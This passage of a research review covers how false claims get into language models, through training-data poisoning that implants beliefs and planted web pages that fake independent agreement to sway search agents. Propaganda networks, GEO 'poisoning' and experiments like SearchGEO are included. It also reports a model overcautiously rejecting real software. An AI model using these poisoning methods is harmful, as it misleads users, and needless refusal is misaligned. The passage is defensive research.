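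The variety helped even though it added no new source. A document about oven safety and another about recipes can teach the model different consequences of the same claim, but neither makes the claim more likely to be true. Like rewritten reports, they add detail, but all of it comes from the same invented claim. Software that removes near-identical pages would miss most of these documents.

### How deep the belief goes

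Slocum and colleagues compared this training with the most convincing of 20 system prompts, the instructions a developer puts at the start of the context. Both methods made the model use the false claim in related tasks. But when the researchers challenged the model or told it to reason from first principles, the prompted model often abandoned the belief, while the trained model usually kept it. Giving a trained Qwen model more time to reason also made little difference to its belief.

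The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's internal activity. A detector trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter detector, trained to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated a model's internal states into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared less often when a model repeated a false claim it had been trained on than when it dealt with other false claims.

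Sutradhar and Roger also found that when an ordinary model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always said the claim came from the prompt. A user who sees that can question the source. Training usually leaves no record of where a claim came from, so the model presents it as its own knowledge.

However, a model that repeats a claim doesn't always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The models then played games in which they answered seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight city cards. The rule chose the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage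 points more often than after matching training on true statements.

The game makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the individual answers already showed a gap between repeating a fact and using it. The reverse also happened, as some facts that a model still got right in direct tests led to more wrong choices in the game. The training statements followed simple templates, so the results fit the finding that paraphrases are better at teaching a model to repeat a claim than to apply it. Differences in the models and in the plausibility of the claims could also explain why Slocum and colleagues found deeper beliefs.

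Tian and Rizoiu also used real posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with allegedly lighting fires deliberately. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arson arrests. After training on these posts, Qwen3.5 asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The models often did not reproduce the exact number but still repeated the story, so a fact-checker who asked only for the number could miss that they had learned it.

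### Training on claims marked as false

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each synthetic document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A second version also specified which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

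Researchers call this negation neglect, and it also occurs when a notice labels the documents as fiction. This is possibly because training rewards the model for predicting every token, and each document has a short notice that the claim is false followed by hundreds of tokens that present it as true. By contrast, a single note in Gemini Pro's context about a wire story was enough to make it reject every claim.

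A different instruction did work when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by telling it to pretend a false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest the model had learned to play a role in which the claim was true, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. The same instruction weakened belief but did not prevent it when placed at the top of documents instead of conversations.

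These experiments do not show that fact-checks spread the claims they correct. The synthetic documents kept asserting the falsehood after the notice, while a good fact-check also states what is true. The corrected bushfire posts replaced the false account instead of labelling it, and they led to far fewer false assertions than the originals.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

If some sites are usually right, a model might learn during training to absorb more from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found a small effect of this kind in an artificial setting (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*).

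In one experiment, researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

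The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions or answers. When tested, it answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag than about the others. It had learned from the first set how much to rely on definitions with each tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because they didn't design the training to teach the model how to learn.

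The effect disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. It was first noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. A possible explanation is that earlier training aligns the weight changes from a reliable definition with those needed to answer questions about it. Measurements of the weight changes supported this but did not establish the cause. It is still puzzling that, when asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

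Web pages rarely carry such a clear and consistent label. Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary text by rewriting their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. These changes did not affect how strongly the model believed the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

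This is evidence against a strong effect of reputation, but it isn't decisive. All the documents in each set supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test what happens when credible and doubtful sources disagree. With 40,000 documents supporting a claim, the credibility of their sources may also have made little further difference.

Finished models also show little sign of having learned which sources are reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims from different sources. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, and larger and newer models did no better at favouring reliable sources. When the models first rated each source, their changes followed their own ratings much more closely than the sources' actual reliability, so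 part of the problem was that they misjudged the sources. Schuster and colleagues did find that models prefer governments and newspapers, a preference presumably learned in training, but models can have that preference without knowing which sources have been right.

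## Where do sources that only look independent come from?

Publishers often reprint agency stories and press releases without meaning to mislead anyone, but a reader or a language model can mistake each reprint for a separate report. Other publishers try to create that impression.

### Copying in the news

Metales and colleagues measured ordinary copying in CC-News, a public collection of news articles from the web. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Their software split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words and looked for pairs from different outlets that shared most of their runs. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%.

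The true share is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the collection, so if an article had a single copy, there was roughly a 72% chance that the sample did not include it. The software also misses rewrites. When the researchers had three language models each rewrite 200 articles the way another newspaper might, the software linked none of the rewrites to their originals. It caught 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and the last 30% of their text.

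Some errors went the other way. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers examined, 27 were different stories with the same standard text, such as a login notice. Removing such text before the comparison eliminated nearly all of these false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%. The other 123 pairs matched for these reasons:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
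| The outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| Both had licensed other content, such as a column | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One republished the other's article | 1 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the pairs without seeing the drafts, including some pairs that the software had not linked. They agreed with each other every time on whether a pair had a shared origin. Common ownership and licensing together account for more pairs than agency stories. This matters because an agency story often carries a credit line, while two papers with the same owner may print nothing to show that they share articles.

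Press releases look rare in this table because the software finds only those that outlets print almost word for word. Metales and colleagues cite a study of British national newspapers by Lewis and colleagues (2008), who found that most press articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. If a reporter writes a new opening for a press release and rephrases the rest, the article counts in the British study, but the software misses it.

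### Mistakes that AI models share

Two websites can publish the same mistake without either copying the other if both use language models to write their pages. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on another set, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

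Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models of similar size or design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Sites that switch to better models may therefore publish fewer errors, but the remaining errors will be more alike. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because people, like models, tend to pick plausible wrong options.

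Suppose two sites each ask a different model a question with four possible answers, and each model is right 80% of the time. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, about 2% of the models' matching answers would be wrong. If the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both erred, the figure would be 3.6%. If they also tended to miss the same questions, so that both were wrong on 10% of questions instead of 4%, it would be 7.9%, about four times what a reader who assumed independence would expect.

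A reader couldn't spot this from the pages, which might have different owners, different wording and no common credit line. Kim and colleagues worked with exam questions and job applications, so their results show that the tendency exists but don't measure how many errors it puts on the web.

### The Pravda network

*Synthetic consensus* is agreement among pages or accounts that one party produced to look independent. The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models this way is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network produces no original content. It publishes in dozens of languages at addresses such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Denmark.news-pravda.com.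 Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, explains in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the sites so hard for people to use that it suspected the real audience was software. It called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a story so that language models will repeat it. A model could pick up the story from its training data or a web search.

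NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social media app. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. One of them cited three articles, all from just one of the network's 150 sites, which was about Trump.

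Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to each chatbot, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on the Pravda sites.

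| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

The two results differ more in how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than in how often they linked to it. The prompts may explain part of the difference in repetition. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were requests for misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for these choices and for not publishing its full set of prompts.

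### Seeding or gaps in coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network because of *data voids*, topics on which reliable pages are scarce. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from the researchers' own prompts about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They reason that if flooding the web had worked in general, the sites should also have appeared in answers about widely covered claims. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

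Successful seeding could produce the same pattern, because a planted page faces the least competition where reliable pages are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but say that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This gives reason to doubt that the network targets gaps, but bulk publishing still fills them. According to an article in Lawfare, a story first spreads through fringe outlets, and AI systems that summarise those outlets then reinforce it.

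NewsGuard's numbers don't establish that the network caused the false answers either. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article, and some of those 56 rejected the claim. At least 95 of the false answers therefore didn't link to the network. Some of them may still have drawn on it, since two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. But a chatbot could also have found the same claims on the sites the network copies from, as NewsGuard points out.

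To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat each prompt with the network's pages removed from the search results. If the answers stayed the same, the network was not needed to produce them. To test whether the network influences models through their training data, researchers could switch off web search and compare how models respond to claims the network had repeated thousands of times and to equally obscure claims it had ignored. Neither audit included such a comparison.

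Later work supports the idea that gaps in coverage matter. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers included in the count. Chatbots did much better on a broader mix of claims from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time on average. They left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when there are many questionable sources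 and few reliable ones. This evidence suggests that both the planted pages and the gap in coverage contribute.

NewsGuard's regular audits of false claims in the news suggest that web search is one route by which such claims reach chatbots' answers. The ten chatbots in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions in the meantime. The rate in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) was over 28%. The claims tested change from one audit to the next, so these figures are only a rough guide to any trend.

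### State media in one language

The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that the Pravda network matters less than openly state-run media. The researchers, who work with a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

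Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of those 4,531 citations, or 1%, led to the Pravda network. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language websites far more often. They rarely told users what these sources were. Of 773 answers that drew on selected state media, 42 named the outlet in the text.

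In September 2026, before the study came out, the centre's director said someone had probably poisoned the models deliberately. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026), he based this on a test with just over 50 questions, and a similar test in one other country had not shown the pattern. The full study did find the pattern elsewhere, with answers in Russian about Sweden's election citing such sources 20.9% of the time. Citations in Latvia also did not increase as the vote approached. The researchers conclude that the difference came mainly from how assistants retrieve pages in Russian.

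These results don't fit the simplest version of the data-void explanation either, because state-linked sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, such as parties' positions, where they appeared in just over half of the answers. A gap could still exist in one language only, since a topic may be well documented in Latvian but thinly covered in Russian. The study also measured how often answers cited these sources, and the answers that did were generally factual, so a high citation rate doesn't mean a high rate of false claims.

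The same caution applies to the American Sunlight Project's estimate that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The project multiplied the estimated number of all chatbot answers about Ukraine by 18%, the share of answers in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) that cited sources attributable to the Russian state. The result therefore reveals little about the effect of the covert network.

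Pages in Russian can also agree because their authors risk punishment if they disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, notes that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses other views on some subjects. An author who cannot legally publish a denial would agree whether or not the claim was true, so by Goldman's test the agreement adds no weight, even without copying or central coordination. NPR reports that a study in *Nature* found models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom.

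### Planting a false claim on purpose

Journalists and researchers have planted harmless falsehoods online to see how little it takes to get AI systems to repeat them. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first in a contest he had made up. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours.

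A single page produced this result, so repetition cannot explain it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. The search tools had nothing to compare the page with and accepted it, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a single report. A careful reader would have noticed that the man ranked first was also the ranking's only source.

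In early 2024, a research team that included Osmanovic Thunström published four texts about bixonimania, a disease the team had invented. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they were two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which publishes studies before peer review. The lead author's invented name translates as "lying loser". According to Futurism, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all treated the disease as real. ChatGPT described it as probably made up, then a few days later as real.

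Four texts on two sites could look like several authors describing the same condition, but the team did not test whether one text would have been enough. The type of publication may have mattered more than the number of texts. Osmanovic Thunström expressed surprise that AI systems had given preprints so much weight.

Reporters from the state-owned China Media Group invented a smart wristband for a consumer programme. They called it the Apollo-9 and gave it "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a needle-free blood glucose monitor. They used commercial software called Liqing to spread articles about it. China Daily reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours of the reporters uploading more than a dozen articles.

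According to the China Media Project (2026), the campaign also used AI-written reviews under the names of fictional consumers and invented experts to promote the product. Three days later, several AI services were recommending it. The number of articles and the variety of supposed authors might both have helped, but the reporters did not try just one article for comparison. Researchers can separate these effects in controlled tests on search agents by varying how many pages they plant.

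A false story can also appear under a real publisher's name. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a single video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

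### The business of writing for AI answers

Software such as Liqing is used for *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), the trade of writing and placing pages so that AI systems will find and repeat them. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to move a page up the search results. Much of it can be harmless. For example, the maker of the water filter might publish its test results in a clear table so that a search agent can find them. The harmful version, which people in China call "poisoning", involves publishing large amounts of false material online so that many sources seem to agree.

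The incentive to manipulate chatbot answers is growing as people ask chatbots questions they once typed into search engines. Caixin Global (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's projection that traditional search traffic would fall by 25% in 2026, and a forecast that the GEO market will reach $7.3 billion by 2031. Neither figure measures how much manipulation takes place. Caixin is especially concerned about investors who question a chatbot instead of reading company filings, since anyone who influences the answer could influence their decisions.

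Political groups could use the same methods. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of answers used the foundation's material in ways that could spread propaganda, such as repeating a claim uncritically, and 52% rejected the claims. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini used one of the foundation's articles as a source for an answer about a gruesome false story. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only to developers.

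Demos started from a single organisation's output, so the test shows that one well-placed publisher can supply an AI answer without a network of 150 sites. It doesn't rule out that other sites also carried the stories. Carl Miller of Demos said that GEO companies were rapidly developing skills that hostile groups could use, though the companies were not waging information war for governments.

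## Can planted pages that agree sway an AI that searches the web?

Planted pages can sway many AI models that search the web, and several pages that seem independent sway some models far more often than a single page does. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the search results.

### Three pages for one invented product

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* describes SearchGEO, a test with 11 questions each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For every question, the researchers invented a product or service and had GPT-5.4 mini write pages that recommend it. They then edited the pages to remove signs that a model had written them.

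The agent's search tool returned up to ten real Google results but replaced one or three of them with planted pages, which were never published. The agent could search again, and searches on other subjects returned only real pages. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the invented product, even with caveats.

In the forged authority condition, a single planted page appears to come from an institution or an expert. In the synthetic consensus condition, three pages of different kinds, such as a news article and a forum thread, recommend the product without referring to one another. In the citation chain condition, a review cites an authoritative-looking page, and a forum thread cites both. All 13 models answered all 44 questions in each condition. The table gives the success rates for eight of them.

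| Model | Forged authority (1 page) | Synthetic consensus (3 pages) | Citation chain (3 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
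| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The two most resistant models seem to have avoided being swayed for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that the planted results might be coordinated and based its answers on the real ones. GPT-5.4 mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9 searches per question, but still recommended the invented product in almost a third of the citation chain cases.

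The success rate also varied by subject. Across all the models, synthetic consensus succeeded on 42% of legal questions and 38% of consumer technology questions, but on only about 10% of finance questions and 8% of health questions.

The results for the citation chain are the hardest to reconcile with probability theory. Its links show that the review and the forum thread both draw on the first page, so the three pages together should count as weaker evidence than three that seem independent. But in all ten models outside the Gemini family, the chain did at least as well as the consensus. The researchers suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they recommend something unfamiliar. The averages don't show how much the extra pages contributed, because the consensus and the chain each displaced three real results, while the forged authority displaced only one.

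Hiding commands to the agent in a page's code worked in only 0.3% of cases. The researchers argue that models have learned to refuse suspicious instructions, but a page that recommends a product contains no instruction to refuse.

### Distinct sources or copies?

The researchers tested how the number of planted pages affected the success rate, using only Gemini 3 Flash. In the consensus condition, the rate was 39% of questions with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. It rose similarly with the citation chain. But it stayed roughly flat when the researchers planted one, two or three copies of the forged authority page. They conclude that the effect comes from distinct sources rather than repetition.

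In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeating one user's table had a large effect. The two findings may be compatible, because Schuster and colleagues measured answer probabilities, which can rise without changing the answer, while SearchGEO counted only finished recommendations. Gemini 3 Flash could also write out an answer, search again and compare the copies with real results, and these steps might help a model discount a repeated page.

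The copies in SearchGEO also came from a single source. SearchGEO did not test one text under three names, which swayed Llama 3.2 even though copies from one newspaper did not. The distinct pages in SearchGEO differed in publisher, kind of site and content, so the flat result for copies doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, varied the number of publishers while keeping the number of reports at three. All three reports rested on one false, unsupported statement. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrongly treated the statement as verified in 75.0% of cases when one publisher had issued all three reports and in 78.3% when several publishers had. Repeating a single report three times also gave 75.0%. More publisher names therefore added little or nothing. However, in half of the tasks the model made the mistake every time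 in both conditions, so the rate could not rise. In the other half, it rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two cases in 30.

A simpler explanation of the SearchGEO results is that each added page is another chance to persuade the model, even if agreement between the pages has no effect. If each page had a separate 39% chance of persuading Gemini 3 Flash, two pages would succeed 63% of the time and three would succeed 77% of the time. The observed rates were 55% and 77%, so the rise is no larger than separate chances would produce. Copies of one page would add no new chances, because a text that fails to persuade the model once is likely to fail again. To test this explanation, researchers could plant three pages that each promote a different invented product and count how often the answer recommends any of them. If agreement itself persuades the model, three pages promoting the same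 product should succeed more often.

### Getting the pages into the results

SearchGEO assumes that the planted pages have already reached the top results. The agent's first search always returned them, so the success rates don't measure how easily a real site could rank that high.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on the real web for each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The page appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when it was on a site with medium or high visibility to search engines. An appearance could be a citation, an uncredited use of the page's content or just a link, so these rates are not comparable with SearchGEO's recommendation rates. The questions also contained the planted page's terms. The results show that a single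 page can reach users when a topic has little reliable coverage.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, found that models sometimes recommended an invented brand even when most of the search results they read were unaltered. For each of 225 products, the researchers saved ten real search results, most of them in Chinese, and replaced the main brand name in some of the pages with an invented one. Twelve models then recommended products from these results. Depending on the model, they recommended the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases when only the first page was altered, and in 13% to 74% when the top three were.

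Position mattered a great deal for a single page. In six open models, an altered page anywhere from second to tenth place had an effect in only 1% to 4% of cases. SearchGEO found no significant effect of position for three planted pages that agreed, which succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. The test used 44 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

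Someone who wants a planted post to rank high in search results may not need to control a respected site, because the post can benefit from the standing of the site that hosts it. In Luo and Chen's sample, the first result for 52% of the queries came from a forum, blog platform or other site where users can post.

The two experiments rank the models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand for 50% of Luo and Chen's products but never recommended an invented product in SearchGEO's main test. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall success rate in SearchGEO but the lowest in Luo and Chen's test, at 13%. A possible reason is that Luo and Chen changed only the brand name in otherwise genuine pages. When they fabricated whole pages instead, eleven of the twelve models recommended more fakes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended fewer. It may be good at spotting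 invented pages but not invented names in real ones. Another possible reason is that Luo and Chen's models could not search again. A low attack success rate on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another kind of planted page.

Knowing the subject gave the models some protection. They recommended the invented brand in 82% of cases for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. They resisted best in categories where six of the models, when asked without any pages, tended to name the same real brands.

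### When caution rejects real products

A model can avoid every planted product by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar, but then it also turns down real ones. SearchGEO found this in tests that asked about add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. These recommendations were riskier because the user might install the software straight away.

With only real search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten scenarios. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although both exist. GPT-5.4 mini gave a suitably careful answer in all ten. When the researchers planted three agreeing pages about an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill every time, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it.

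GPT-5.4 mini's near-perfect record on ordinary products didn't carry over to software add-ons. In 18 cases covering three assistants, it accepted 17 of the invented skills, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Claude's caution seems to have depended on what the skill could do. In four scenarios, the researchers changed the task to one that only reads information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It made no wrong rejections in 11 checks on another assistant and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. These tests are too small to show how often cautious models reject real products.

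### Agents that investigate for longer

Deep-search agents run many searches and choose which pages to open, so they have more chances to check a claim. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten such agents on 120 shopping questions. They kept the invented brand, the false claim and the number of planted pages the same, and varied only how the pages presented the claim, at three levels. At the first level, the pages only asserted the claim. At the second, theyworked it into guides and reviews. At the third, they also supplied apparent support, such as ratings, certificates and user feedback.

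Agents that encountered a planted page recommended the invented brand 43% of the time on average at the first level, 48% at the second and 51% at the third. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 30% to 52%, but Kimi K3's hardly changed. Judging from the percentages, each model encountered a planted page on only about 60 questions at each level, so small differences between models mean little.

The agents' ability to recognise bad evidence fell much more. A judge model scored from 0 to 2 how well each agent identified support that wasn't really independent or claims it couldn't verify. The average score dropped from 1.02 to 0.33. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. The pages at the third level also looked more official than those at the first, so their apparent authority could partly explain the drop.

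Agents rarely looked for independent evidence about the brand. Under the standard prompt, they searched for it and opened a new, unplanted page in about 2% of cases. A prompt warning them about planted pages raised this to 17% at all three levels, yet recommendations rose from 29% at the first level to 39% at the third. Better-supported claims therefore survived the same rate of checking more often. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes cross-checking as the most natural defence and says it has become a target for that reason.

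In this test, reasoning lowered the rate of bad recommendations under the standard prompt by 10 points in Kimi K3 and 16 in Qwen3.8-27B. Luo and Chen found that reasoning raised the rate in two smaller models, by 9 and 18 points. The results may differ because their models could only think further about the altered pages, whereas a deep-search agent can look for other evidence. The difference in model strength might also explain it.

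Planted pages can also influence where an agent looks next. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared a single page for an invented product with six unconnected pages and with a network of linked pages. Averaged across three models, each tested on two sets of questions, the agents recommended the product 48% of the time with one page, 56% with six unconnected pages and 68% with the network.

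The network may have done better than the single page because the agents read more of it. In one set of questions, GPT-5.1 opened the first planted result in 42% of cases with the network and 14% with the single page. When Ye and colleagues controlled for this by making GPT-5.1 open the first planted page every time, adding links to the supporting pages still raised recommendations by 6 to 23 points. In one comparison, recommendations rose 8 points even though the agent never followed a link, so either the visible links made the page more convincing or the difference was due to chance. The study has no significance tests, and one of its two sets contains only 64 questions.

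### Unsupported conclusions from true evidence

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate pages, so checking each page for accuracy isn't enough to protect it. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents correct evidence about a question close to the one the user had asked, and some agents answered the wrong question. For example, an agent might read accurate test results for a manufacturer's larger water filter and conclude that the smaller one also removes lead. *Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that such evidence reduced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average.

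People can also arrange true statements to suggest a particular conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,090 rumours about six news events. For each rumour, GPT-4.1 mini selected truthful fragments from public material and arranged them into a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. An agent summarised the posts and then judged whether they supported the rumour.

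In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first person killed, though none of the posts established this. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The rumours in this collection are unconfirmed claims, not all of them false, so the figure measures how often agents went beyond their evidence, not how often they were wrong.

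The agents accepted 77% of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours when several model instances had drafted, ordered and revised the posts, compared with 27% when one instance had produced them from a single prompt. Acceptance rose as the material got longer, peaked at intermediate lengths, and then fell.

Asking several agents did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues had five instances of a model read the same posts and took a majority vote, and acceptance was still 60% to 75% across the groups of models. When another model reviewed the posts and the five reports, acceptance was 58% to 70%. The five reports were all based on the same posts, like Bara's 32 readings of one memo, so their agreement mostly showed that the models interpreted the posts the same way.

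### Accounts that imitate a crowd

Someone can also fake agreement by running many social media accounts, whose posts a search agent may later read as the views of many people. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated such accounts in a discussion among 200 artificial users modelled on the histories of real Reddit users. They added 80 coordinated AI accounts that argued against the most common position and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

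The effect varied widely by topic. The share of simulated users who opposed capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, and the share who opposed abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%. Opposition to feminism barely changed. In further runs on abortion, 5 or 20 coordinated accounts had no detectable effect, but one began to appear at 40 accounts.

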